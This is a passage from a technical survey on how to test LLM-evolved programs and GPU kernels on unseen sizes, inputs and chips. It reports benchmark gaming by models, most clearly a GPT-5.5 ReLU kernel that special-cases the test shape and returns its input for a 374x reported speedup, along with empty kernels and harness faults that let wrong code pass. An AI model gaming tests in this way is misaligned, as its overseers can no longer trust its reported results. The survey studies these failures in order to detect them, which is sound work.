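| Uniform | 500 | 5.37% | 3.11% |
| Uniform | 1,000 | 4.94% | 2.47% |
| Weibull | 5,000 | 3.98% | 0.68% |
| Weibull | 10,000 | 3.90% | 0.32% |
| Weibull | 100,000 | 3.79% | 0.03% |

The advantage over best fit grows with length, which is the opposite of what happened to many kernels. The Weibull results suggest this is because the evolved rule wastes roughly a dozen bins however long the sequence is, so the waste is a smaller share of the total in longer sequences. Five thousand of these items need about 2,000 bins, so a gap of 0.68% is about 14 bins. The gap is about 13 bins at 10,000 items and about 12 at 100,000.

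Herrmann and Pallez (2025), in *An In-depth Study of LLM Contributions to the Bin Packing Problem*, worked out what the rules do. The rule for uniform sizes puts each item in a bin where it would leave at most 7 units free. If there is no such bin, it uses the first one that would still have more than 21 units free, opening a new bin if necessary. It therefore never leaves a space of 8 to 21 units. No item is smaller than 20, so a space of 15, for example, could never be filled. The rule avoids this waste by keeping bins open until an item fits closely.

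That helps only if enough items are still to come. When Herrmann and Pallez ran the rule on 1,000 random sequences, it did worse on average than best fit for sequences of fewer than 90 items. FunSearch searched on sequences of 120 items, just above that point, and tested on sequences at least that long. The longer sequences made the rule look better, but a held-out length of 60 would have exposed the weakness.

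### The same number of items, but different items

The thresholds of 7 and 21 suit items between 20 and 100. If every item had size 1, the rule would leave 22 units free in each bin and use about 17% more bins than necessary, however long the sequence.

*Beyond the Hype* (Sim et al., 2025) compared machine-evolved packing rules with standard ones on a broad collection of benchmark problems. Most of the evolved rules did well only on narrow groups of similar instances, while simple older rules generalised better. Herrmann and Pallez found the same when they changed the parameters of the uniform and Weibull distributions. On one Weibull distribution with larger items, FunSearch's rule did so badly that its results did not fit on their graph.

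These findings are compatible with FunSearch's, because FunSearch's tests changed the number of items but kept the same mix of sizes. A warehouse whose parcels always have the same mix could reasonably use such a specialised rule. But the tests on longer sequences gave no evidence of how the rule would perform on a different mix.

Bin capacity matters too. In *EPOCH*, Gungordu, Tursucular and colleagues (2026) compared several search methods on four visible Weibull sequences of 1,000 or 5,000 items, all with bins of capacity 100. Their method, EPOCH, fine-tunes the language model during the search. ReEvo, an earlier method, has a model write comments on its results between rounds. The table gives the mean gap of each method's best rule on new sequences. EPOCH used Llama-3.1-8B and ReEvo used GPT-4o-mini.

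| Items | Bin capacity | Best fit | ReEvo | EPOCH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 4.77% | 3.74% | 2.99% |
| 5,000 | 100 | 4.31% | 3.09% | 1.66% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 4.05% | 2.84% | 1.33% |
| 1,000 | 500 | 0.25% | 0.40% | 0.30% |
| 5,000 | 500 | 0.55% | 0.69% | 0.32% |
| 10,000 | 500 | 0.47% | 0.53% | 0.28% |

ReEvo's rules beat best fit at every length with the capacity used in the search, and lost to it at every length with the new capacity of 500. Gungordu and colleagues class only the 10,000-item sets as unfamiliar, although the search never used a capacity of 500 either. The losses at that capacity are small compared with the variation between runs, so ReEvo's rules may not be worse than best fit there. Best fit is also within 0.55% of the bound, which leaves almost no room for improvement, as with a kernel whose seed is already at the roofline.

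### Routes through 20 to 200 cities

Gungordu and colleagues also tested the travelling-salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a set of cities. The program being searched for is a rule that chooses which unvisited city to go to next, so any complete trip is valid and only its length counts. The search used 64 random maps of 50 cities. The tests used 300 new maps at each of four sizes and measured the gap in length to the tours found by LKH-3, a strong conventional solver. Both evolved methods in this table used Llama-3.1-8B, and the figures are means over five runs.

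| Cities | Nearest neighbour | EPOCH, one rule | EPOCH, best of ten rules | ReEvo, one rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 17.64% | 6.19% | 2.81% | 10.58% |
| 50 | 21.96% | 9.61% | 5.73% | 14.87% |
| 100 | 24.58% | 11.63% | 8.15% | 18.38% |
| 200 | 26.10% | 13.57% | 10.74% | 26.06% |

The gap of EPOCH's single rule more than doubles between 20 and 200 cities, but that alone doesn't show overfitting to small maps. Nearest neighbour, which always goes to the closest unvisited city and was never tuned on any map, also gets worse as the maps grow. EPOCH's tours are about 10% shorter than nearest neighbour's at all four sizes, so by this measure, the counterpart of a self-speedup, its advantage did not shrink on larger maps.

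EPOCH's rule looks less favourable when measured by the share of nearest neighbour's excess length it removes, which falls from 65% at 20 cities to 56% at 50 and 48% at 200. The ratio of tour lengths shows what a user saves by switching rules, while the share of the excess shows how much of the possible improvement the rule achieves. A paper should report a fixed baseline's gap at the same size alongside each held-out gap, so that readers can calculate both measures.

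ReEvo failed more clearly at 200 cities. Its tours were about 6% shorter than nearest neighbour's at 50 cities and no shorter at 200. The standard deviation across the five runs rose from 1.36 to 12.93 percentage points. Four runs with gaps near 20% and one near 50% would produce roughly these figures, so most of the loss may come from a single bad rule that showed little sign of trouble at 50 cities.

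EPOCH's best-of-ten column comes from running ten rules on every map and keeping the shortest tour. A delivery company could do this with ten times the computation, because it can compare the routes before anyone drives them, but an online packer can't, because the items are already in the bins by the time it knows which rule did best. EPOCH's best packing result, an average gap of 0.64% over the six test sets, depends on choosing the best of four rules for each sequence after the fact. Its best single rule averaged 1.15%, about the same as the 1.17% of CALM, a rival method that also fine-tunes its model.

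### Mathematical constructions for every *n*

In mathematics, the best possible value is sometimes known exactly at every size. In *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) used AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. For some of these, they asked for a program that takes any $n$, then scored it on a range of values of $n$.

One problem, from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, is to cover an $n \times n$ grid with as few rectangular tiles as possible while leaving exactly one square uncovered in each row and column. If $n$ is a perfect square, the minimum is $n+2\sqrt{n}-3$, which is 45 tiles for $n=36$. The prompt asked for a construction that works for all $n$, but the score used only perfect squares. AlphaEvolve found programs that were optimal for all the perfect squares. When Georgiev and colleagues ran one of them on every $n$, it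 was optimal for some of the other values and used too many tiles for the rest.

This is a single problem, but the result is unusually easy to interpret because no hardware limit or loose bound can explain the extra tiles. The instruction to cover every $n$ was evidently not enough when most values of $n$ did not affect the score.

Averaging over many sizes can also give the largest ones too much weight. For the Thomson problem, which asks how to arrange $N$ electrons on a sphere with the least energy, Georgiev and colleagues describe a score that averages the energies at 21 values of $N$ from 4 to 500. The energy grows roughly as $N^2/2$. Unless the evaluator rescales the energies, the 13 values of $N$ up to 100 contribute only about 2% of the total, and a 1% improvement at 500 counts about 27 times as much as one at 100. A program could do poorly at most of the listed sizes with little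 effect on its score. Dividing each energy by the best known value for that $N$ would give the sizes equal weight.

Georgiev and colleagues found that programs generalised better when the agent saw its earlier solutions only for small $n$, though they offer this as practical experience and give no figures. The idea is that small solutions make a pattern easier to spot, and the larger sizes then test whether it continues. In the tiling problem, for example, the score still covered both small and large grids, so the finding does not mean that testing fewer sizes is better.

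A mathematical construction can also have something that no number of held-out sizes provides, namely a proof. A Kakeya set is a set of points that contains a line in every direction, and the aim is to make it small. AlphaEvolve searched for such sets in spaces built from the numbers modulo a prime $p$, with a score averaged over many large primes. In three dimensions it found a construction with at most

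$$\frac{p^3}{4}+\frac{7p^2}{8}-\frac{1}{8}$$

points, for every prime that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4. Two other AI systems then proved the result and turned the proof into a form that the proof checker Lean could verify. The proof covers infinitely many sizes and states exactly which primes they are. A kernel's correctness could in principle have a similar proof, but its speed depends on the chip.

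### Unseen workloads in a processor cache

When a processor's cache is full, a replacement policy decides which block of data to discard. How well a policy works depends on the order in which a program uses its data. *MOSAIC* (Mhapsekar, Contreras and colleagues, 2026) therefore withheld workloads rather than cache sizes. It evolved policies on memory traces from some programs and tested them on traces from others.

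MOSAIC, the paper's own search method, gives the model short written lessons from earlier attempts instead of the code of the best policies. When progress stops, it prompts the model to combine two good but different policies. The hit rate is the share of requests the cache can serve without going to main memory.

| Search method | Peak hit rate, main search workload | Mean hit rate, four held-out workloads | Drop in points |
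|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve, adapted | 40.7% | 28.2% | 12.5 |
| Graph-of-Thought | 42.0% | 30.5% | 11.5 |
| FunSearch, adapted | 22.0% | 18.5% | 3.5 |
| MOSAIC | 51.1% | 47.9% | 3.2 |

On individual held-out workloads, the AlphaEvolve and Graph-of-Thought policies lost about 9 to 14 points, while MOSAIC's lost 1.6 to 4.1. FunSearch's policy had a small drop, but this doesn't count in its favour because the policy was poor to begin with.

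However, each drop compares hit rates on different programs, and some programs reuse their data much less than others. A hit rate of 28% on one workload could therefore be closer to the best possible than 41% on another. The best possible hit rate can be calculated in hindsight using Bélády's rule, which discards the block whose next use is furthest away. Dividing each method's hit rate by that figure would have made the workloads comparable. Since every method was tested on the same held-out workloads, the difference of about nine points between AlphaEvolve's drop and MOSAIC's is more informative than either drop alone.

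Even that difference may not be entirely due to the search method. Mhapsekar and colleagues built the AlphaEvolve version themselves and ran it on gpt-oss-20b, a small open model, while MOSAIC alternated between four models. They report a common budget of 50 iterations, but MOSAIC's peak of 51.1% came at iteration 265 of a longer run.

The second comparison addresses the problem of unequal workloads. It uses ten programs, with seven visible and three held out in each of three splits, chosen so that the splits are about equally difficult. It also measures instructions per cycle, which is closer to what a user cares about than the hit rate, because some misses delay the processor much more than others. MOSAIC's policies lost 0.31% on the held-out programs, and those of nine other configurations lost 1.0 to 2.4%. These losses are much smaller, but they changed the ranking. The configuration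 with the highest visible score finished second, and the one with the third-highest finished eighth out of ten.

The held-out workloads also changed how valuable MOSAIC's parts appeared. Removing the step that combines two policies lowered the peak hit rate by 7.8 points on the main search workload, but lowered the held-out mean by 21.8 points. Judging the step by the search workload alone would therefore have underestimated its held-out benefit by nearly two-thirds.

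Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Let the Barbarians In*, draw a similar lesson from ten case studies in computer systems. They advise scoring programs on varied workloads that include edge cases, so that the agent can't hard-code behaviour for a narrow set. One study concerns spot instances, cloud machines that cost 60 to 90% less than ordinary ones but can become unavailable at any time. The program decides when to run a job on them and when to use full-price machines to meet the deadline. Scoring it on only one pattern of availability led to worse results.

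In the main experiment, Cheng and colleagues gave the agent feedback from 30% of the recorded availability traces in each configuration and reported results on the full set. The final policy's average savings were 6% higher than those of the best published method. But the full set includes the visible 30%, so a gain of 13% on those traces and 3% on the rest would produce the same average. Reporting results on the other 70% separately would have made this a held-out test without extra runs. The unseen traces also test whether the policy is valid, because missing a single deadline counts as a failure.

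### A frozen program or a frozen search?

All the tests described so far in this section run a finished program unchanged on a new case. Some papers report a different test, in which a fixed search procedure runs on a new case and produces a new solution for it. Both kinds of test can be called "generalisation".

*ADAPT for Science* (Feng, Ni and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of the second kind on gravitational-wave detector design. Each task fixes a topology, which is an arrangement of optical components, and the goal is to find the component settings that give the lowest loss in a physics simulator. ADAPT uses language models to evolve both a rule for choosing a starting design from earlier detectors and an optimiser that improves that design. Feng and colleagues withheld eight topologies from all of this development.

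On each of the eight topologies, ADAPT begins with 64 designs adapted from other topologies and simulates each one once. It keeps eight, optimises each for three minutes, continues with the best two, and then uses the remaining time on one. Its mean loss was 0.204, compared with 0.452 for the best conventional optimiser and 0.540 for the best general-purpose agent, all with the same time limit. ADAPT beat these competitors on all eight, although on one topology a simplified version of ADAPT with a standard optimiser did 9% better than the full system.

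This is good evidence that the search procedure works on new detectors, but it is no evidence that a finished design would work on another topology, because the procedure optimised a new design for each topology using the simulator's feedback. The equivalent for GPU code would be to let the agent tune a new kernel at the held-out size. GPT-5.5 might well write an excellent 256-point Fourier transform if it received timings at that size, but the kernel it had already written would be just as slow there.

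Mhapsekar and colleagues test finished cache policies on held-out workloads. They also say that their framework, MOSAIC, "transfers" to prefetching (loading data before the processor requests it), but for that result MOSAIC ran a new search and produced a new program.

The distinction also affects Herrmann and Pallez's criticism of FunSearch. They propose a simple packing rule with two adjustable thresholds and call it more general than the evolved rules. With suitable thresholds, it used 0.71% fewer bins than FunSearch's rule on the uniform distribution and 0.12% fewer on the Weibull distribution. But they chose the thresholds separately for each distribution, and they acknowledge that with fixed thresholds their rule is as specialised as FunSearch's. The form of the rule generalises when combined with the tuning, which takes a few minutes on a laptop.

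A warehouse that can collect a sample of its parcels first can accept a few minutes of tuning. That doesn't help when a program receives an unfamiliar mix without warning, and a library can't wait a week for a new kernel search when a caller passes an unexpected shape. The relevant test therefore depends on the user's situation. If the program will run unchanged, the experimenter has to freeze it before the test. If a new search is realistic, the experimenter should report the time and data it uses as part of the result, and give every competing method the same time and the same data from the new case.

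After a new search, only some programs need another held-out test. A detector design is used only on the topology it was optimised for, so its loss on that topology is the result that matters, provided the simulator is accurate. A packing rule tuned on a sample of parcels will later handle other parcels, so the experimenter has to score it on fresh sequences.

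## Which errors does an unseen size miss?

Running a finished program at a new size exposes an error only if the error's effect changes with size. Suppose a fault in the measurement multiplies every reported speedup by $c$, and the true speedups are $s_v$ on the visible sizes and $s_h$ on the held-out one. The generalisation gap is then

$$\frac{c\,s_v-c\,s_h}{c\,s_v}=\frac{s_v-s_h}{s_v},$$

so the fault cancels out. If $c=2$, a kernel that really runs at 0.9 times the seed's speed everywhere appears to run at 1.8 times its speed everywhere, and counts as a win that transferred in full.

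Wrong answers can go undetected in a similar way. The test data at a new size usually come from the same generator, so a shortcut that relies on the generator's values will pass there too.

### New values and a faster baseline

*KernelBench-Verified* checks for both problems. In May 2026 its researchers gave seven models the 250 KernelBench problems: 100 single operations, 100 short chains of operations and 50 complete networks. Each model made five attempts at each problem without feedback, and the fastest correct kernel counted. The experiment therefore tests kernels written in a single attempt rather than kernels selected by a search.

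The researchers then changed two things, starting with the baseline. By default, PyTorch multiplies matrices of 32-bit numbers on the GPU's ordinary arithmetic units. A single setting moves this work to the much faster tensor cores and uses a slightly less precise format called TF32. A kernel that only calls NVIDIA's matrix library with TF32 on looks much faster than default PyTorch, and it will look faster at any size where multiplication takes most of the time.

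The second change was to the input values, which KernelBench draws uniformly between 0 and 1. The hidden test runs each kernel on the original values, on the same values multiplied by 3 and by 0.01, and on their negatives. A kernel that fails on any of these sets counts as incorrect. The timings still use the original values.

GPT-5.5 had the best overall result, but its geometric mean speedup fell from 1.43 to 0.88. None of the other models reached 1 either.

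Most of the fall came from the faster baseline. On chains of operations, that baseline alone cut GPT-5.5's mean from 1.67 to 0.88, and the hidden values lowered it only to 0.85. The hidden values mattered more on single operations, where they cut the mean from 1.37 to 1.17 before the faster baseline lowered it to 0.90.

The hidden values alone affected 11.6% of the problems, the baseline alone affected 21.2%, and both affected another 2.4%. A problem counts as affected by the hidden values if at least one of the seven models wrote a kernel that passed the standard test but failed the hidden one, so the 11.6% is not the failure rate of any model.

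The figure of 0.88 also depends on which baseline is realistic. With 16-bit numbers, for which PyTorch uses tensor cores by default, GPT-5.5's mean on the chains was 1.63. But the researchers did not use PyTorch's compiler, which can merge operations automatically and would probably have reduced the models' advantage. The right baseline is whatever the user would otherwise run. A self-speedup has the same weakness as a speedup over default PyTorch, because a slow seed program inflates it at every size.

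### The kernel that returned its input

ReLU, a common operation in neural networks, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. KernelBench tests it on a tensor of 4,096 by 393,216 values between 0 and 1, so the correct output is identical to the input. GPT-5.5's kernel, which had a reported speedup of 374x, returns the input without computing anything if the tensor has exactly those dimensions. For any other shape, it runs an ordinary ReLU kernel.

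If the ordinary kernel is correct and about as fast as PyTorch, the possible tests would give these results:

| Size | Input values | Answer | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 to 1 | correct | 374× |
| New | 0 to 1 | correct | about 1× |
| New | negative | correct | about 1× |
| Original | negative | wrong | meaningless |

This ReLU kernel would pass a correctness test at a new size. A speed test would show that the gain had vanished, but an experimenter could easily misread the reason, because the result looks like that of GPT-5.5's Fourier transform, which had good code for the visible sizes and slow code for the rest. The ReLU kernel's fault is in its code for the visible size, and only negative inputs at that size reveal it.

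Without the check on dimensions, the kernel would be even harder to catch. It would return its input at every size, which is the right answer for all values between 0 and 1, and run far faster than PyTorch, so a test on a held-out size would show excellent transfer.

A roofline calculation catches both versions without any new data. The tensor is 6.4 GB and an H200 moves 4.8 TB a second, so reading the input and writing the output takes at least 2.7 milliseconds. A kernel that did this work could be 374 times as fast as PyTorch only if PyTorch took about a second. Gallego's roofline scores make this calculation easy because they do not depend on a reference program. Gallego also recommends searching the code for branches that test configuration values, which would take seconds to find the version that contains such a branch but would miss the one that doesn't.

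The ReLU kernel's 374-fold speedup, on one problem in a hundred, raises the geometric mean by about 6%. If its replacement ran at PyTorch's speed, this kernel accounts for more than a third of the drop that the hidden values caused on single operations.

### Errors that new values also miss

New values can expose honest mistakes as well as shortcuts. GPT-5.5 wrote a normalisation kernel that calculates the variance as the mean of the squares minus the square of the mean. This subtracts two nearly equal numbers, which magnifies rounding errors. The kernel passed on values between 0 and 1 but was off by up to 0.236 on the larger values and 0.089 on the smaller ones.

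Other errors went undetected at all the hidden values. At every size, Kimi K2.6's kernel for hinge loss, a measure of classification error, multiplies each entry in a square table by the label for its row instead of its column. The kernel returns an average over 32,768 × 32,768 random entries, which is almost the same as the correct average. For a table with $n$ rows, the two typically differ by about $0.4/n$, or 0.00001 here, far below the tolerance of 0.001. At 32 × 32 the difference would be about 0.013, so a test at a small held-out size would usually have caught the error.

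GPT-5.5's kernel for cumulative products shows why kernels also need to be timed on new values. It stops working along a row once the running product reaches zero, which happens within about 150 of the 32,768 elements when the values lie between 0 and 1. Although *KernelBench-Verified* classes this as a hack, the answers are right, because a product that has reached zero stays there for any finite input. The speedup of 4.3 depends on the values, however, and would shrink or disappear if they were close to 1.

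Some tasks hardly test the program. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, point out that KernelBench includes functions whose outputs do not change with its random inputs. One is ReLU applied to $x-2$. If $x$ is between 0 and 1, the answer is always zero, so a kernel that writes only zeros passes at every size unless a test includes a value above 2. Another is the mean of a softmax. Softmax outputs add up to 1, so their mean over a row of $n$ numbers is $1/n$, whatever the numbers are.

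No test input can expose a shortcut if the correct output is the same for every input. *KernelBench-Verified* found three problems whose chains of operations always produce zero. GPT-5.5 detected this and returned zeros, with speedups of 71×, 34× and 235×. These programs are correct but don't show skill at writing kernels, so the researchers removed the three problems.

Zhu and colleagues estimate that KernelBench's tests overstated the share of correct kernels by 31 percentage points. They had the model o3-mini write extra tests, checked these by hand, and ran them on kernels from Lange and colleagues' agent. The estimate mixes several kinds of error, because KernelBench's tests had left both shapes and memory layouts unchanged. One of the faulty kernels fails only when it has more threads than the row has elements, which a new size could expose. The 31 points are not broken down by kind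 of error, so they do not show how much a held-out size would have missed.

### Faults in the harness

A test harness can supply the right answer by mistake. In *Kevin*, Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write kernels and found this fault in the original KernelBench harness. The harness ran the reference program immediately before the candidate, and the candidate's output could occupy the memory that had just held the reference's output. A kernel that computed only part of the answer would pass, because the correct values for the rest were still in memory.

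An unseen size doesn't expose a candidate kernel that skips part of its output if the harness runs the reference first, because the reference fills memory that the kernel then reuses with correct values at that size too. A kernel that computes half the output might take half the time at every size, so it would seem to be both general and twice as fast. Baronio and colleagues fixed this by running the candidate first.

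Such faults may be common. *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?* (2026) reports ten measurement errors in 19 experiments. Each error led to a confident but wrong conclusion before the researchers noticed it. In one, a missing random seed gave the candidate different weights from the reference. Two errors hid real speedups. Running a known-good, hand-written kernel through the whole pipeline revealed four of the errors.

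The opposite control is a program that does nothing. Zhu and colleagues recommend this control for benchmarks in general. If an empty kernel passes, the harness or the test data must be faulty.

### Repeated runs and proofs

A test at an unseen size can miss a race, in which two GPU threads access the same memory with nothing enforcing the order and at least one of them writes to it. The result may depend on which thread accesses the memory first, so a kernel with a race can pass once at the visible sizes and once at the held-out size, then fail in use.

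Vedadi Gargary, Ebner and colleagues (2026), in *RESOLVE*, describe a three-stage check that covers races and errors too small for ordinary tests to notice:

1. The system runs the kernel several times on the same input, delays some memory operations to change the order of events, and compares the results bit by bit.
2. An agent rewrites the kernel and the reference with as little parallelism as possible. The system accepts each rewrite only if it reproduces the original's output exactly on every test.
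3. Agents translate both rewrites into a language for verified programs and prove that they compute the same function on real numbers. Rounding plays no part in the proof, so it needs no tolerance.

The researchers tested the first stage by planting synchronisation errors in kernels. The system caught 92 of the 143 altered kernels, and repeated runs without any delays were enough to catch 90 of those. In 31 of the kernels it missed, the planted error either never ran or never changed the output. The other 20 had errors involving threads in the same group of 32, which the delays cannot separate.

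They also had GPT-5.6 Sol write 100 kernels that passed KernelBench's own tests. Two of them, for the functions ELU and hardtanh, were empty. The researchers do not know why the model produced them. Both functions leave values between 0 and 1 unchanged, so a program that returned its input would pass a test using only those values, as the ReLU kernel did. Reused output memory could also have let the empty kernels pass.

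Fifteen of the kernels matched the reference bit for bit and needed no proof. Vedadi Gargary and colleagues took 14 others through all three stages and completed 11 proofs. Two attempts stopped because the proof language lacked certain instructions, and one because the kernel used an approximation to the exponential function. The median time for the 14 was 143 minutes per kernel, with about 5.7 million tokens of input to the agents. The first stage took about a minute and a half.

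Vu and Tan (2026), in *RACER*, show why proof can be worth the effort. Their tool runs a kernel and a reference on symbols instead of numbers and compares the resulting formulas. They found 82 errors in published GPU libraries and judged that testing could detect only 47 of them, even if it tried every possible input value at the right settings, with an ordinary tolerance. Their tool helped to find all 82, so the proportion may not apply to GPU errors in general.

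One reported error is in a normalisation kernel that adds a small constant $\varepsilon$ when it should subtract it to recover the variance. The result is too large by $2\varepsilon$ at every size, which is within the tolerance for rounding. Another kernel adds its results to an uninitialised memory cell, so its sum is right whenever the cell happens to contain zero, as it often does during testing.

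A proof does not replace testing at a held-out size. RESOLVE assumes fixed shapes and RACER compares two kernels at one chosen configuration, so Opus 4.7's sampler could in principle pass either check at 32 dimensions and still be wrong at 24. RESOLVE also relies on testing to connect the optimised kernel to the simpler program in the proof, so its guarantee is weaker than a direct proof about the kernel.

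### A different chip

An experimenter normally times the visible and held-out sizes on the same chip, so neither result shows how the kernel would run on another. Moving to another chip changes the balance between arithmetic and memory speed, which can greatly affect how a kernel compares with PyTorch. In an example from *KernelBench-Verified*, GPT-5.5 merged the last four steps of a five-step chain into one kernel. This strategy ran at 0.21 times PyTorch's speed with 32-bit numbers and 1.70 times with 16-bit numbers, which speed up the multiplication and leave memory traffic as a larger share of the total time.

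Correctness may carry over between chips more easily than speed. *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* ran 26 test kernels on five types of NVIDIA GPU and got the same results on each, catching all ten planted errors and passing all 16 correct kernels. The planted errors were mistakes in the logic, however, and a race may well appear on one chip but not on another. Speed has to be measured again on each chip, and Baronio and colleagues limit their speedup claims to the sizes they tested on an H200.

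### Matching the test to the error

| Error | Likely result at an unseen size | Test that can expose it | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut that relies on input values | Correct, and fast unless tied to a size | New values at the visible sizes, with timings | A few extra runs |
| Slow baseline | Gain persists | Best standard alternative; roofline calculation | One more program to time |
| Task with a constant answer | Correct and fast | Reference program on varied inputs | A few runs per task |
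| Harness that supplies the answer | Correct and fast | Candidate before reference; empty kernel | Almost nothing |
| Race | Usually correct | Repeated runs with delays | Minutes per kernel |
| Uninitialised memory | Usually correct | Memory filled with arbitrary values before each run | A few extra runs |
| Wrong formula within the tolerance | Correct | Proof | Hours per kernel and millions of tokens |
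| Tuning for one chip | Gain persists | Timings on other chips | Access to the hardware |

The baseline and the harness need checking before the search starts, because the loop will promote any program that benefits from a fault in them. Proofs and tests on other chips can wait until the search has produced a final program. New input values, like new sizes, can be divided so that some are used in the search and others are withheld for the final test.
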